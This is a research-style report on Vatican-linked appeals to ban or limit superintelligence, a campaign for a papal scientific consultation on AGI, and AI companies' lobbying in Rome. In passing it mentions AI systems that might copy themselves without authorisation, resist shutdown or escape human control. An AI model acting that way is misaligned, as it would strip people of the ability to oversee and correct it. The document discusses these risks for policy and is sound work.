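*Audience with participants in the "World Meeting on Human Fraternity"* (Holy See Press Office, 2025) records that Leo met all the participants in the fraternity meeting on the morning of 12 September. In *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV to the Participants* (Leo XIV, 2025), he spoke about war, migrants, the poor and the loneliness of "a hyper-connected life". He thanked the Nobel laureates present for drafting the Declaration on Human Fraternity of June 2023, but did not mention AI or the appeal. This omission proves little, since the drafters published the appeal that same day and he may not have seen it when he spoke.

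Nobody has said who delivered the appeal to Leo, or when. Belisario described a document "to be delivered to Pope Leo XIV", and the Future of Life Institute wrote that Tegmark and others had signed it "to present to Pope Leo". Only Birhane used the past tense, referring to the declaration "we produced and presented to Pope Leo XIV". It probably reached Leo's staff, since a Vatican foundation commissioned it and Benanti led the drafting, but whether Leo read it is unknown.

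Trinity College Dublin went further and reported that Leo took part in the discussion and reaffirmed Francis's support for a single agreement on the use of AI. This is doubtful, because his published address contains no such endorsement and Belisario and Boersch do not mention him joining them. The university's page also says the participants urged local and international initiatives for "new forms of social philanthropy", which closely resembles Leo's request that morning for "new forms of social charity". The page seems to merge the pope's speech to the whole meeting with the work of the AI group.

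No reply from Leo to the appeal has come to light. Popes rarely answer open letters in public, so his silence does not show that he disagreed, but it cannot be cited as support for a ban either.

### Whose appeal it was

The drafters called themselves "an independent roundtable", but some later described the group in grander terms. Trombetti's company, Translated (2025), announced that a working group had formed "to advise Pope Leo XIV on AI-related issues", and Boersch wrote of an "international Vatican working group".

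Church bodies convened the group and lent it a room, and a friar chaired it, but no department of the Holy See or pontifical academy signed the text, and no drafter signed on the Holy See's behalf. The document's form also suggests the group was not an official advisory body, since people whom a pope has asked for advice do not usually give it in an open letter to him and all global leaders. Creatori di Futuro names the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development among the promoters of the fraternity meeting, though Leo left it out when he listed the organisers. Even if the dicastery helped, promoting a festival with fifteen roundtables does not amount to approving what one of them wrote.

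The Nobel laureates Maria Ressa, a journalist, and Giorgio Parisi, a physicist, added their names the day after publication. Belisario hoped to open the appeal to public signatures and present them to international institutions. It drew some outside attention in the following weeks. Nathan Gardels, editor of the American magazine Noema, reproduced several of the principles in *'Only God Can Save Us'* after visiting a Vatican seminar on AI. *'Only God Can Save Us'* included the principle against uncontrollable systems but left out the ban on superintelligence and the treaty. Gardels thought the wave of such appeals "in some ways more alarmist than warranted" but a necessary counterweight to the AI industry. He also noted that the AI pioneers in the group had gone on to sign the Statement on Superintelligence that October.

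Benanti later repeated much of the appeal in his own name in *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*. The article follows the appeal almost clause by clause, from the two conditions for superintelligence to the right to live free of AI, and adds a religious argument that no algorithm can possess "the breath of life". One reader objected that even if people have souls and machines do not, that does not limit what machines can do. Transformer published the article as opinion, but under a headline that presented as the whole Church's an argument Benanti had first worked out with seventeen other people, many of them secular.

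## Vatican-linked figures and public statements on superintelligence

Paolo Benanti, the friar who was scientific coordinator of the September appeal, also signed a second call for a ban on superintelligence, the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute (FLI) launched on 22 October 2025. Both FLI and the press highlighted his signature. Chase Hardin of FLI called him "Papal AI Advisor" in the launch press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence* (Hardin, 2026), which FLI's website now dates to March 2026. Transformer gave him a similar title in the headline of its article, *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, which disclosed FLI's donations to Transformer's publisher.

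### Benanti's role

Paolo Benanti's titles of adviser and consultant suggest a formal Vatican post, but no record of one has come to light. An AP profile from January 2024 described him as the Vatican's "go-to person" on AI and as someone Francis listened to. *How the Vatican Is Shaping the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Tews, 2025) introduced him as an adviser to both Francis and Leo. His byline in Transformer describes him as an adviser to "the Vatican", and *Paolo Benanti*, a profile by Georgetown University's Berkley Center, calls him a "Vatican consultant". When the Vatican reported his July 2024 talk in Hiroshima, it used none of these titles and introduced him as a professor at the Pontifical Gregorian University.

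He stopped teaching at the Gregorian in 2025 and is now at LUISS, a university in Rome. His strongest remaining link to a Vatican body is the RenAIssance Foundation, where he is scientific director. The foundation shares its secretary general with the Pontifical Academy for Life, according to the Rome Call for AI Ethics website. He also chairs an Italian government commission on AI and used to sit on a UN advisory body, according to Zeale's *Nature op-ed*. He can most safely be described as a priest whom the Vatican consults about AI and to whom Francis listened. It is unknown how often Leo listens to him.

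Benanti almost certainly signed on his own behalf. FLI presented him as one individual among many, and neither its release nor the launch coverage names a Vatican department, or the serving head of one, as a supporter. There is also no sign that FLI asked such officials and they declined. Benanti is evidently careful about the Vatican label. He told Tews in July, before signing, that "the Vatican and I are two different entities", though he was separating his own career from the history of the Vatican's interest in AI, not commenting on the statement. In the same interview he explained that the Rome Call is not the "Vatican Call" because its organisers wanted a text that people of any faith could accept.

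### One clause in two texts

The Statement is a single sentence, with a short introductory note by FLI. It closely matches one clause of the September appeal.

| | September appeal | Statement on Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Development "should not be allowed until" two conditions hold | A "prohibition", "not lifted before" two conditions hold |
| Scientific condition | "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" | The same eleven words |
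| Public condition | "clear and broad public consent" | "strong public buy-in" |
| Meaning of superintelligence | Systems "with the potential to surpass human intelligence" | Systems that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks" |
| Extinction | Absent | One of the concerns in FLI's introductory note |

The eleven shared words, including the slightly odd "it will be done", can hardly be a coincidence. The two texts also involved many of the same people. Six of the appeal's eighteen drafters are among the signatories Hardin named: Benanti, Bengio, Hinton, Russell, Harari and will.i.am. A seventh drafter, Tegmark, is president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which also sent a staff member, William Jones, to the September gathering.

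It is harder to say who wrote the clause first. The drafters published the appeal on 12 September, well before the Statement's launch, but the Future of Life Institute (FLI) dates the Statement to 22 September, so it may already have had a draft when the group met in Rome. Tegmark could have brought the clause to that meeting, and getting FLI's wording into an appeal that a Vatican foundation had commissioned would count as a success for its outreach. He could also have taken the clause from the meeting, in which case FLI borrowed it from a group where it had one seat. Either way, neither Leo nor any Vatican department approved the clause.

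Signatories also read the Statement differently. Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and compared it to an ordinary safety requirement. The actor Stephen Fry called superintelligence "a frontier too far" and thought by definition nobody could control it. If Fry is right, nobody could ever meet the scientific condition and the ban would be permanent. Benanti's signature does not show which of these views he holds.

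### Benanti's argument in Transformer

Benanti gave his reasons in December 2025, in the article for Transformer that reused much of the appeal. He wrote that for a Christian, human intelligence includes wisdom and moral reasoning and belongs to the soul, so confusing it with data processing is "a grave spiritual and ontological error". He concluded that machines should serve people and have no authority over them. He feared that people would accidentally set up "a new, lifeless authority" by giving up their own decisions. He therefore repeated the appeal's condemnation of uncontrollable systems and of delegating too much.

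He turned to superintelligence only after this, writing that its development must not go ahead "without sufficient oversight". He also asked for "broad, verified scientific consensus" that developers can build advanced AI safely, along with clear public consent. This is a little softer than the Statement he had signed in October. He did not mention the Statement or use the words "ban" or "prohibition", and a government could claim that a licensing scheme provides sufficient oversight. "Verified" is a stronger word than any in the Statement, but he did not say who would do the verifying.

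Benanti's reasoning for the conclusion also differed from the campaigners'. His main worry was that people would lose their agency and become redundant, which is closer to the passive loss of control that Francis had warned the G7 about. He did not mention extinction or explain how a system might become uncontrollable.

The reader who objected to Benanti's reliance on the soul agreed with most of the article but argued that nobody knows "what exactly souls *do*", so the lack of one cannot show that AI will never be creative enough to be dangerous. This is a fair warning about how others might use the argument, but Benanti did not draw that conclusion himself. He allowed that engineers might reach "the functional benchmarks" of AGI and denied only that the result would have subjective experience. His demand for proof of control would make little sense if he thought a machine without a soul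 must be harmless. Still, the objection exposes a gap, because he never said what a machine without wisdom might be able to do to people.

The same reader and one other objected to Benanti's view that AI systems should never be granted rights. Benanti had written that a computer "likely" cannot produce subjective experience, and that uncertainty makes the claim a weak basis for a permanent rule. The first reader would rather risk showing compassion to a machine that feels nothing. Benanti did not reply to either reader in the comments.

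In a July interview with Tews, Benanti said that the ethics of technology studies how each technology shifts power once people use it, and does not sort technologies into good and bad. Speaking of AI that steers people's choices, he said it was not a question of "allowing or preventing some kind of technology". By mid-September he had helped write a text that would prevent one kind, superintelligence. He may regard it as an exception. But he was working with Bengio, Hinton and Tegmark in those same months, and they may well have changed his mind, although he has never said so. He wrote about power again the following year, in a *Nature* article about Leo's encyclical. In the lines Zeale quoted, he called the encyclical "a diagnosis of who governs AI and on whose behalf".

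### Christian and Jewish leaders in Rome

On the day FLI launched the Statement, another group in Rome signed a text with a very similar clause. About 40 religious leaders, academics and AI specialists had spent two days at a summit on AI ethics. Deseret News' *Would your favorite AI tool get an F in faith and protecting children from sexual abuse* (2025) dates the signing to Wednesday 22 October, at the Chancellery Palace, while Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders* gives 23 October. According to EPPC (2025), a Washington think tank whose president signed, the American Security Foundation organised both the event and the statement. The initiative was therefore American, though the statement quoted Leo's wish for a "serene and informed conversation" about AI and cited Francis on the Rome Call.

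The signatories wrote that humans must agree on a "collective moral red line" and not develop superintelligence until they agree that it is "safe, controllable, and desired by the broader public". They defined superintelligence as AI that can "outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks", which is almost exactly Hardin's definition in the FLI release. They left out the requirement for scientific consensus, so scientists would have no special say in when development could proceed.

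Someone involved had probably seen FLI's text before its launch. Two evangelical leaders, Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, signed both statements. Benanti helped open the summit and knew the September clause well. But the definition is common, and no published account explains how the passage came to be included.

Superintelligence was a small part of the summit. Deseret News described a ten-page paper built on five principles, including accuracy and privacy, and a plan for four universities to build a tool that grades chatbots on how they treat religion. Participants talked about child abuse, addictive algorithms and antisemitic chatbots. The newspaper did not mention the clause on superintelligence. Christian Daily reported that Kristine Torjesen, president of the Christian science organisation BioLogos, cited biased answers and facial recognition used against minorities as her reasons for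 signing. She also wanted an international ban on autonomous warfare by AI. Her signature is weak evidence that she fears losing control of superintelligence, and the same is true of other signatories who never commented on that clause.

According to Deseret News, the Catholics at the summit included Benanti, Father John Paul Kimes of Notre Dame's law school, and Father Jordi Pujol, who teaches at the Pontifical University of the Holy Cross in Rome. The published accounts do not establish whether any of the three signed.

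### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

A month before the summit, campaigners launched a broader appeal, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, at the UN General Assembly. Its signatories urged governments to agree on international limits for AI by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". Two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, run the campaign. Seven people who signed the September appeal also signed the Global Call, including Bengio, Tegmark and Maria Ressa. None of the prominent signatories listed on the campaign's website holds a Vatican office.

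The organisers did not ask for a ban on superintelligence and deliberately left the choice of red lines to later talks between scientists and diplomats. The red lines they gave as examples would still cover much of what the campaigners fear. One would prohibit AI that can copy or greatly improve itself without human authorisation, and another would prohibit systems that people could not shut down immediately after losing control of them. This looser request attracted some people in the industry, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton.

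In an account of progress since the launch, the organisers also named Pope Francis among leaders who support binding international limits on AI, although he had died five months before the launch. They were presumably referring to the call for a treaty in his 2024 peace message, which their campaign did not influence.

### The Rome Declaration of July 2026

The scientists wrote to Pope Leo in September 2025, and by the following summer some of them were quoting him. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Rome Declaration: Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) uses his phrase "unarmed and disarming peace" and promises support for efforts "in the spirit of" his encyclical.

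More than 200 people attended the assembly from 14 to 16 July at Borgo Laudato Si', in the papal gardens at Castel Gandolfo. Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026) counted 30 Nobel laureates and around 20 leading AI researchers. Clarke's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (2026) reports that staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also came. The event grew out of the movement against nuclear weapons. A laureates' assembly in Chicago the year before had dealt with preventing nuclear war and asked states only for more dialogue about AI. Panels on the first two days in Italy concentrated on the nuclear order and military AI, according to *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026) by Pugwash, a scientists' organisation that helped to run the event.

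The declaration does not use the word "superintelligence". Its nearest equivalent is the clause on fully automated self-improvement, in which AI systems would develop better AI systems without people. The clause's condition is that someone can monitor and halt the systems. This is much easier to meet than the condition in FLI's Statement, because a company could decide for itself that it had met it, without waiting for other scientists or the public to agree. The only new treaty on AI that the declaration proposes would forbid AI's "reckless integration" into the command and control of nuclear weapons, but the declaration does not define "reckless".

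Their request for a coordinated slowdown went further than most earlier Vatican-linked statements. Clarke reported that Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, called the declaration "a useful starting point" and said its value would depend on governments turning it into rules.

Cardinal Baldassare Reina, the vicar general of the Diocese of Rome, is the most senior churchman known to have spoken in support of any of these texts. Adibuah reported in *Echoing Pope Leo XIV, experts sign Rome declaration on limits for AI* that Reina attended the signing at Rome's city hall on 16 July, but did not say that he signed. Reina said that "no machine, no algorithm, and no autonomous system" belongs at the centre of decisions on which humanity's survival depends. His quoted remarks concerned who should make such decisions, especially nuclear ones, and did not endorse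 a slowdown.

Religion Watch described the assembly as a bid by the Vatican to act as a "moral convenor" for scientists and politicians. The physicist Brian Schmidt, one of the laureates, said the scientists gained a larger audience, because he might reach a million people but the pope could reach 2 billion.

### The Holy See at the United Nations

The Holy See's diplomats have been more cautious than the people who have met on its property. On 19 June 2026, they spoke in New York at a UN meeting with the co-chairs of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a new body that assesses the technology's risks and effects. The co-chairs, Bengio and Ressa, had both signed the appeal nine months earlier asking Leo to uphold a ban on superintelligence.

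The Holy See Mission (2026) thanked them for their briefings and welcomed the panel's task of producing "evidence-based scientific assessments". The delegation quoted Leo's point, from his encyclical, that the long-term effects of new technologies are hard to judge because the technologies are not yet fully predictable. It called rigorous assessment "an act of responsibility" and said it was needed all the more because AI was developing faster than the rules for it. It did not mention superintelligence, loss of control or a prohibition. A month earlier, Leo XIV had cited AI's possible effects on "humanity as a whole" as one reason for creating the Inter-Dicasterial Commission, but the delegation did not say what such effects might be.

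The omission in New York is weak evidence by itself, because a speech welcoming a scientific panel is an unlikely place to announce support for a ban. The Holy See had a better opportunity on 7 July at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, where rules were the subject. Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, its representative there, said that robust governance did not mean "placing limits on AI as obstacles for their own sake", according to *Holy See: Robust governance on AI is needed to ensure it serves humanity* (de Carvalho, 2026). He wanted human oversight of every critical choice an automated system makes, and a chain of accountability from developers to the organisations that use their systems.

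Balestrero argued that only persons can bear full moral responsibility, so people must not surrender theirs to an algorithm. Benanti had made a similar argument in December and had also demanded scientific consensus before anyone builds superintelligence. In de Carvalho's report, Balestrero did not make that demand. He singled out the danger that a few powerful corporations would control the technology with no institutions able to restrain them.

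## The campaign for a Vatican scientific consultation on AGI

John-Clark Levin wanted the Vatican to study AGI, while other campaigners were drafting bans on superintelligence. He is research lead at Kurzweil Technologies, the laboratory of computer scientist and Google futurist Ray Kurzweil. Hart, who spoke to Levin before and after a papal audience in November 2025, gives the fullest account of his campaign. It relies heavily on Levin's own telling, especially about how people in Rome received him.

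Levin had been thinking about the effects of superintelligence since well before ChatGPT, and he was at ease among Catholics. Robert Prevost, the future Leo XIV, had twice visited Levin's high school in California as head of the Augustinian order. Soon after Prevost became pope in May 2025, Levin attended an AI ethics conference at the Pontifical Academy of Sciences. He met others there who wanted the Vatican to engage with AGI, and he started to build a network when he returned home.

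By December the group had about three dozen academics, scientists, policy researchers and priests, whom Levin half-jokingly called the "AI Avengers". They met online to work out how to get the Vatican's attention, explain the science to priests and help the Holy See if it began to form a position on AGI. Levin thought that the people who belonged to both the Catholic and the AI safety worlds "could probably fit in an elevator". Hart does not list the group's members, so their standing in Rome is hard to judge.

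### What Levin asked for

Levin asked the Vatican first to treat AGI as a real prospect and then to hold a consultation of experts. The Academy of Sciences or the Academy of Social Sciences would probably run it, and the experts would examine AGI's benefits as well as its risks. Hart does not say how long the work would take, who would choose the experts or whether the Vatican would publish the results.

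Levin insisted that AGI be a subject of its own. Treating it as a branch of AI, he said, would be like studying the Industrial Revolution by looking only at the spinning jenny, an early machine for spinning several threads at once. The academies' existing work therefore did not satisfy him. The Pontifical Academy of Sciences had held a workshop on robotics, AI and humanity in May 2019 (Pontifical Academy of Sciences, 2024), but AGI was not the subject.

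The comparison with the spinning jenny is imperfect because historians know what followed that invention, whereas a panel on AGI would have to rely largely on forecasts. Levin answered that waiting for certainty would mean acting too late, because he thought the severe danger was only several years away.

A pope could have granted the request without accepting that AI might escape human control. Levin said in Catholic Futurist's *Can the Pope stop the AI arms race?*, a podcast discussion from around the time of the November forum, that stories about robots turning evil were not completely implausible but often a distraction. He worried more about engineered diseases. He explained that natural viruses tend either to spread easily or to kill most of the people they infect, and that a capable enough AI might find a genetic sequence that does both.

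Levin was also hopeful about medicine. When the standard treatments for his mother's lymphoma failed in 2022, her doctors happened to know of an experimental one that worked. He said anyone could now get the same suggestion from a free chatbot.

Joanna Wiaterek, who writes about AI governance, proposed a different kind of consultation in *Vatican Request for Information on the State of AI*. The Holy See would publicly invite evidence from anyone with relevant knowledge, including former employees of AI companies and Catholics with no contacts in Rome, and keep the invitation open while the pope worked on an encyclical. She estimated that perhaps a few hundred people know what the most advanced systems can do, and that most of them work for companies with a financial interest in the answer. She thought a company would find it embarrassing to ignore a request from the pope or mislead him, though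 she expected some to try to shape the results.

Levin's version would face the same problem. He wanted to reach the Vatican before large technology companies persuaded it to take a relaxed view of AGI. But Wiaterek pointed out in *Could the Vatican mediate US-China AI peace?* that the Academy of Sciences includes Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. An academy inquiry might therefore draw on one of the people building AGI, which would give it expertise it could hardly find elsewhere but also an obvious conflict of interest.

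### The climate precedent

The campaign's model was Pope Francis's consultation with scientists before *Laudato Si'*. In May 2014 the Academy of Sciences and the Academy of Social Sciences held a joint workshop called "Sustainable Humanity, Sustainable Nature", which brought natural scientists together with economists and other scholars. A Vatican department led by Cardinal Peter Turkson prepared an early draft of the encyclical, and theologians and other Vatican offices commented on later versions. Francis published it in June 2015, and the climate physicist Hans Joachim Schellnhuber helped present it.

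The scientists' role in *Laudato Si'* was to describe the problem. Francis summarised the state of the environment in the first chapter, then turned to what Christians should think and do about it. Levin hoped for the same division of labour on AGI, with scientists telling the pope what it might do and leaving the theology to him.

In *Laudato Si'*, Francis could cite "a very solid scientific consensus" on global warming, but experts are too divided on AGI for any panel to honestly give Leo a similar statement. A good panel could still tell him where experts disagree and what evidence would settle it. The climate workshop was also easier to start because earlier popes had already spoken about the environment, so Francis conceded nothing by consulting scientists. Leo would grant the first half of Levin's request just by opening an inquiry into AGI.

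The workshop took place thirteen months before the encyclical. Levin delivered his letter only about six months before Leo signed *Magnifica Humanitas*, so a consultation that moved at the same speed would have come too late for the encyclical even if the Vatican had agreed at once. Levin told Hart that even if the pope were "bowled over" by his message, setting up and carrying out a consultation would take a long time.

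Turkson, who knew the earlier process first-hand, had become chancellor of the Academy of Sciences by the time of the May 2024 conference, which McLellan (2024) covered in *Tech leaders discuss AI and well-being at Vatican conference*. There is no record of Levin approaching him.

### The Builders AI Forum and the letter

Levin returned to Rome in November 2025 for the second Builders AI Forum. Michael Baggot, a priest and bioethicist, said that he and his colleagues had told Leo about the work and that the pope was welcome to drop in, but Leo did not take part. He sent a short message that urged participants to make sure AI serves human dignity and the common good but did not mention AGI.

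The forum's workshops covered subjects such as healthcare, education and robotics, so Levin organised a dinner and a seminar on AGI. More people wanted to come to the dinner than the restaurant could hold, and the interest among clergy surprised him. This was encouraging, but demand for a dinner held during an AI conference is weak evidence of opinion in the Vatican's departments.

A participant in the seminar had an invitation to a group audience with Pope Leo later that week and offered Levin a spare place. Levin expected a few seconds with the pope and wrote a one-page letter that praised Leo's work on AI, asked for a formal scientific consultation on AGI and offered the help of people who study it.

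The Vatican merged two groups and moved them into a larger room, which ruled out personal conversations, so Levin never got his few seconds with the pope. He gave the letter to one of the pope's secretaries, as protocol required. He expected a form reply at best. Whether Leo read the letter is unknown.

Levin was still optimistic because everyone he had spoken to at the Vatican had been receptive and nobody had called AGI impossible. But he had spoken only to people who agreed to talk to him, and listening politely didn't commit them to anything. He did not report that any official had offered to sponsor a consultation.

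### Where Baggot and Black differ from Levin

Taylor Black, the Microsoft director who had seen a "fantastic opportunity" for the Church in 2024, was by now also the first head of an AI institute at the Catholic University of America. He told Hart that most talk about AI in Rome was "high level" and stuck to familiar themes such as dignity and human flourishing. He liked the Builders forum because people there discussed specifics. He gave no opinion on AGI in the article and may well take it seriously. But his preference for specifics favours tools that people can build now, while Levin was asking the Church to think hard about AGI, which Levin believed did not yet exist.

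Baggot had better access to Leo than Levin did, since he could say that the pope knew about the forum and encouraged it. He also shared some of Levin's fears. In the Catholic Futurist discussion, he said that decent people might rush to build autonomous weapons against their own principles, for fear that a rival power would get ahead. He called this "a kind of existential gamble".

But he talked at greater length about chatbots that people treat as friends or lovers. He had recently attended the launch of a US Senate bill to restrict children's access to them. There he heard from two families who had lost a child to suicide and a third who nearly had. Even if humanity avoided destroying itself with weapons, he said, people might drift into a "parallel world" of artificial relationships and lose the ability to form real ones.

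Levin thought people were neglecting the question of power. He argued that AGI would by default concentrate wealth and political control in a few companies or governments, and that no single government had the right to decide what risks all eight billion people should run. He wanted the Church to call for international democratic control.

A pope could respond to nearly everything that worried Baggot without mentioning AGI. This was still true in July 2026, when Baggot spoke in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Religion and Foreign Policy Webinar*. His examples included companies that use AI to select embryos for height or intelligence, and software that assesses whether people are mentally fit to choose assisted suicide. He thought both reflected a habit of valuing people for what they can do. Levin could agree with him and still think that the Church was focusing on present uses of AI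 when it should be preparing for AGI.

### Why lobby a pope?

The Catholic Church has 1.4 billion members, and schools, charities and diplomats almost everywhere. The Holy See is not trying to build AGI, so it can talk to the United States and China without favouring its own companies. Leo also has the advantages of being American, like most of the leading AI companies, and having a mathematics degree from Villanova University. The degree should help him follow a technical briefing, though it does not equip him to decide between experts who disagree.

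Levin wanted more than the consultation in his letter. He hoped Leo would mediate between Washington and Beijing and speak for poorer countries that have no say in the race between them. He reasoned that China wants trade and influence in Africa and elsewhere in the developing world, so pressure from those countries might ease tensions "by five or ten percent". The number was a guess, but he thought even a small shift could decide whether AGI went well or badly.

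Wiaterek pointed to two precedents. The Academy of Sciences hosted scientists from both sides of the Iron Curtain in the 1980s to discuss nuclear weapons, and the Vatican helped Chile and Argentina reach a peace treaty in 1984. She suggested that the academy host American and Chinese AI scientists for a few days of talks, then bring them back about every six months. This would be more practical than asking the pope to negotiate a treaty, but she acknowledged that the scientists might have little influence on their governments.

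Levin also expected Washington to listen, saying that Vice President JD Vance, a Catholic, had publicly raised the idea of papal mediation. In the interview passage that Wiaterek reproduced, Vance said that the American government was not equipped to give full moral leadership on AI but that the Church was. He did not mention mediation there. His openness to the Church's guidance also did not imply support for a slowdown, since he had just warned that if America paused and China did not, Americans might end up "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI.

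Another possible audience is the staff of AI companies. In ChinaTalk's *Render Unto Caesar, Not Unto Claude* (2026), Levin said that many researchers with no religion had looked forward to hearing from Leo. A researcher who is uneasy about the work may see colleagues carrying on and conclude that no one else feels the same way. A pope who voices that unease in public could show many such researchers that others share it. A religious leader could plausibly affect a technical field this way without changing any law, but Levin offered only his impressions as evidence.

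### Reasons for doubt

The most obvious objection is that the Vatican moves slowly. Wiaterek observed that scientists built the atomic bomb in the early 1940s and that John XXIII's encyclical on nuclear weapons, *Pacem in Terris*, did not appear until 1963. Francis wrote only four encyclicals in twelve years. Leo, however, signed one on AI about a year after his election. So the Vatican can move fast on a subject the pope already cares about, which makes it more important to know who influences him.

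Levin could not find out where Leo's interest in AI came from, and people closer to the Vatican have also been puzzled. Brian Green, an ethicist at Santa Clara University, belongs to an AI research group at the Dicastery for Culture and Education and has taken part in talks between Vatican officials and technology leaders. He told the National Catholic Register that he had "no idea" where the interest came from (*Can Pope Leo Help Stop the ‘AI Arms Race’?*, 2026).

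Green strongly favoured a role for the Church but thought China was "absolutely not willing" to listen to the pope. The Holy See and Beijing have no formal diplomatic relations and have clashed over who appoints bishops. Victor Gaetan, who writes about Vatican diplomacy, saw no sign that either country wanted to negotiate limits and did not expect Leo to mediate. Leo had already met a similar obstacle when he offered the Vatican as a venue for talks between Russia and Ukraine, and later said the Holy See lacked the political leverage to bring them together.

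An academy could still study AGI, since it doesn't need Beijing's permission. But Levin wanted the study to lead to action, and *Laudato Si'* is a less encouraging example of that. A journalist writing in Transformer judged that the encyclical had moved opinion polls slightly and had no obvious long-term effect. That may be too harsh. Governments adopted the Paris climate agreement six months after the encyclical came out, although they had been negotiating for years and nobody can say how much Francis contributed.

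*Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's 1891 encyclical on industrial workers, is the more hopeful comparison. Transformer credited it with helping to inspire child labour laws, shorter working hours and Europe's Christian Democratic parties. But these changes took decades, and Levin thought he had only a few years.

### After the encyclical

Leo's encyclical of May 2026 does not mention AGI, and Field (2026) based her headline, *The Pope isn't AGI-pilled*, on that omission. No reply to Levin's letter has come to light, and there is no sign that the Vatican opened a consultation on AGI in 2026. There is also no public record of what Levin's network did as a group that year.

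The Vatican set up new bodies, but they dealt with AI in general. *Pope Leo launches an AI commission* (Gioino, 2026) covered the Inter-Dicasterial Commission a week before the encyclical came out. The commission has a seat for each of the two academies Levin had in mind, so they could raise AGI there. Tim Hwang, who runs research on Christianity and AI and appeared with Levin on ChinaTalk, thought the commission would matter more than the encyclical's words if the Vatican put real staff and effort behind it. He also wanted the Church to buy computing power and run its own alignment research laboratory, which would let it test claims about AI for itself.

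The Pontifical Academy of Theology had quietly started an observatory on digital technologies a few months earlier, according to USCCB's *Pope will show an ethical code for AI is not enough*. Leo had said that ethics alone could not deal with AI and that people needed to return to the question of what a human being is. Levin, by contrast, wanted scientists to tell the Church what machines might soon be able to do.

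Leo listened to people outside the Church. Vatican News' *Pope Leo XIV on AI* (2026) reports that a message sent on his behalf in July 2026 described the encyclical as the result of listening to people who work with AI. Some of them may have talked about AGI, but that would not amount to a formal inquiry into AGI.

The Nobel laureates' assembly that July came closer in form to the inquiry Levin had asked for, since it brought outside experts together on papal property. Erin Dumbacher, a nuclear security specialist who attended, told the Council on Foreign Relations webinar that the nuclear experts, AI experts and laureates struggled with one another's terms. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage warned them that speed and competition would make loss of human control much more likely. His audience included senior Vatican representatives, though the meeting was about nuclear war. In October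 Leo addressed a gathering of AI scientists that included the AI critic Gary Marcus, who described the day in *Report from the Vatican* (2026). Like the July assembly, this was a meeting rather than an inquiry.

In *Pope Leo's First AI Encyclical*, published the day the encyclical came out, Levin called it wise and practical but was surprised that it left out AGI and catastrophic risk, both of which *Antiqua et Nova* had mentioned. He wrote that the Church would soon need another encyclical on these subjects, ideally before AGI arrived, which he said scientists expected in two to ten years. On ChinaTalk, he repeated his hope for another encyclical and praised the Vatican's openness to evidence. He did not mention a consultation in either place. An encyclical on AGI would be a much bigger commitment than the investigation he had asked for in his letter, which was meant to come before the Vatican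 took a position.

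## AI companies' own access to the Vatican

Levin hoped to reach the Vatican before the large technology companies did, but they had a head start of almost ten years. Church officials and Silicon Valley executives had been meeting privately in Rome at a series of conferences called the Minerva Dialogues. Participants included Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, according to Religion News Service's *Inside the unlikely Vatican-Anthropic relationship that's reshaping the AI ethics debate* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had private audiences with Francis, but there is no record of a safety campaigner getting one.

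### Meetings under Leo XIV

The contacts continued after Leo's election in May 2025. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, planned to meet Vatican officials that June, and Google had been in touch about a possible meeting with the pope, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation carried by Fox Business. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, IBM, Meta and Palantir all sent people to a two-day AI conference in Rome the same month, KVIA reported. Leo sent the conference his message about young people, in which he also warned against confusing access to data with intelligence.

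On 13 November 2025 Leo received participants in a conference on the dignity of children in the age of AI, which an Italian children's hotline sponsored. Executives from Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly attended, though Catholic News Service (2025) described his listeners more generally as academics, AI experts and child-protection professionals. Leo told them that algorithms can easily manipulate children, and he called for stronger safeguards that governments would enforce. The computer scientist Joy Buolamwini gave Leo a copy of her book *Unmasking AI*, as a photograph in Catholic News Service's *Pope calls for greater vigilance over children's access to AI* (2025) shows.

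At another meeting that autumn, held privately at the Vatican, Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, discussed AI ethics with religious thinkers, academics and leading members of the technology industry. She noticed a technology leader at an optional Mass on the first morning. He told her afterwards that he was not Catholic, but that he and his colleagues were building something that would "change life as we know it" and he wanted to keep in touch with what people had always cared about.

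In *The Pope vs. Silicon Valley*, the writer Cal Newport retold Sullivan's story and found the man's answer "chilling" because it fitted Newport's view that AI companies have cast themselves as priests and prophets. Newport does not name the man or his company, and Leo does not appear in the story. Some executives may well go to Rome for personal as well as commercial reasons, but it is unclear from the anecdote what, if anything, they asked the Church to do.

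Politico's *Silicon Valley Takes Its AI Pitch to Pope Leo* (2026), based on interviews with seven people, described "a quiet lobbying push" before the encyclical. On 29 April 2026, Éric Salobir, a French Dominican priest, took representatives of Meta, Google and Amazon to a brief meeting with Leo. Salobir chairs the executive committee of the Human Technology Foundation, whose members include Google and Palantir. After the meeting, the group spent hours at the French embassy to the Holy See with Paolo Ruffini, the Vatican's top communications official, discussing child protection and what happens to human relationships when an AI is always available to talk. One participant said that some executives seemed personally invested while others stayed close to their talking points.

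In early May the American embassy to the Holy See hosted events on AI and work. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who now works for OpenAI, discussed the future of workers with Bishop Paul Tighe, the secretary of the Dicastery for Culture and Education. Noam Yuchtman, an economist who spoke at one of the events, told Politico that the outreach was partly meant to show the Vatican that some companies take an ethical approach.

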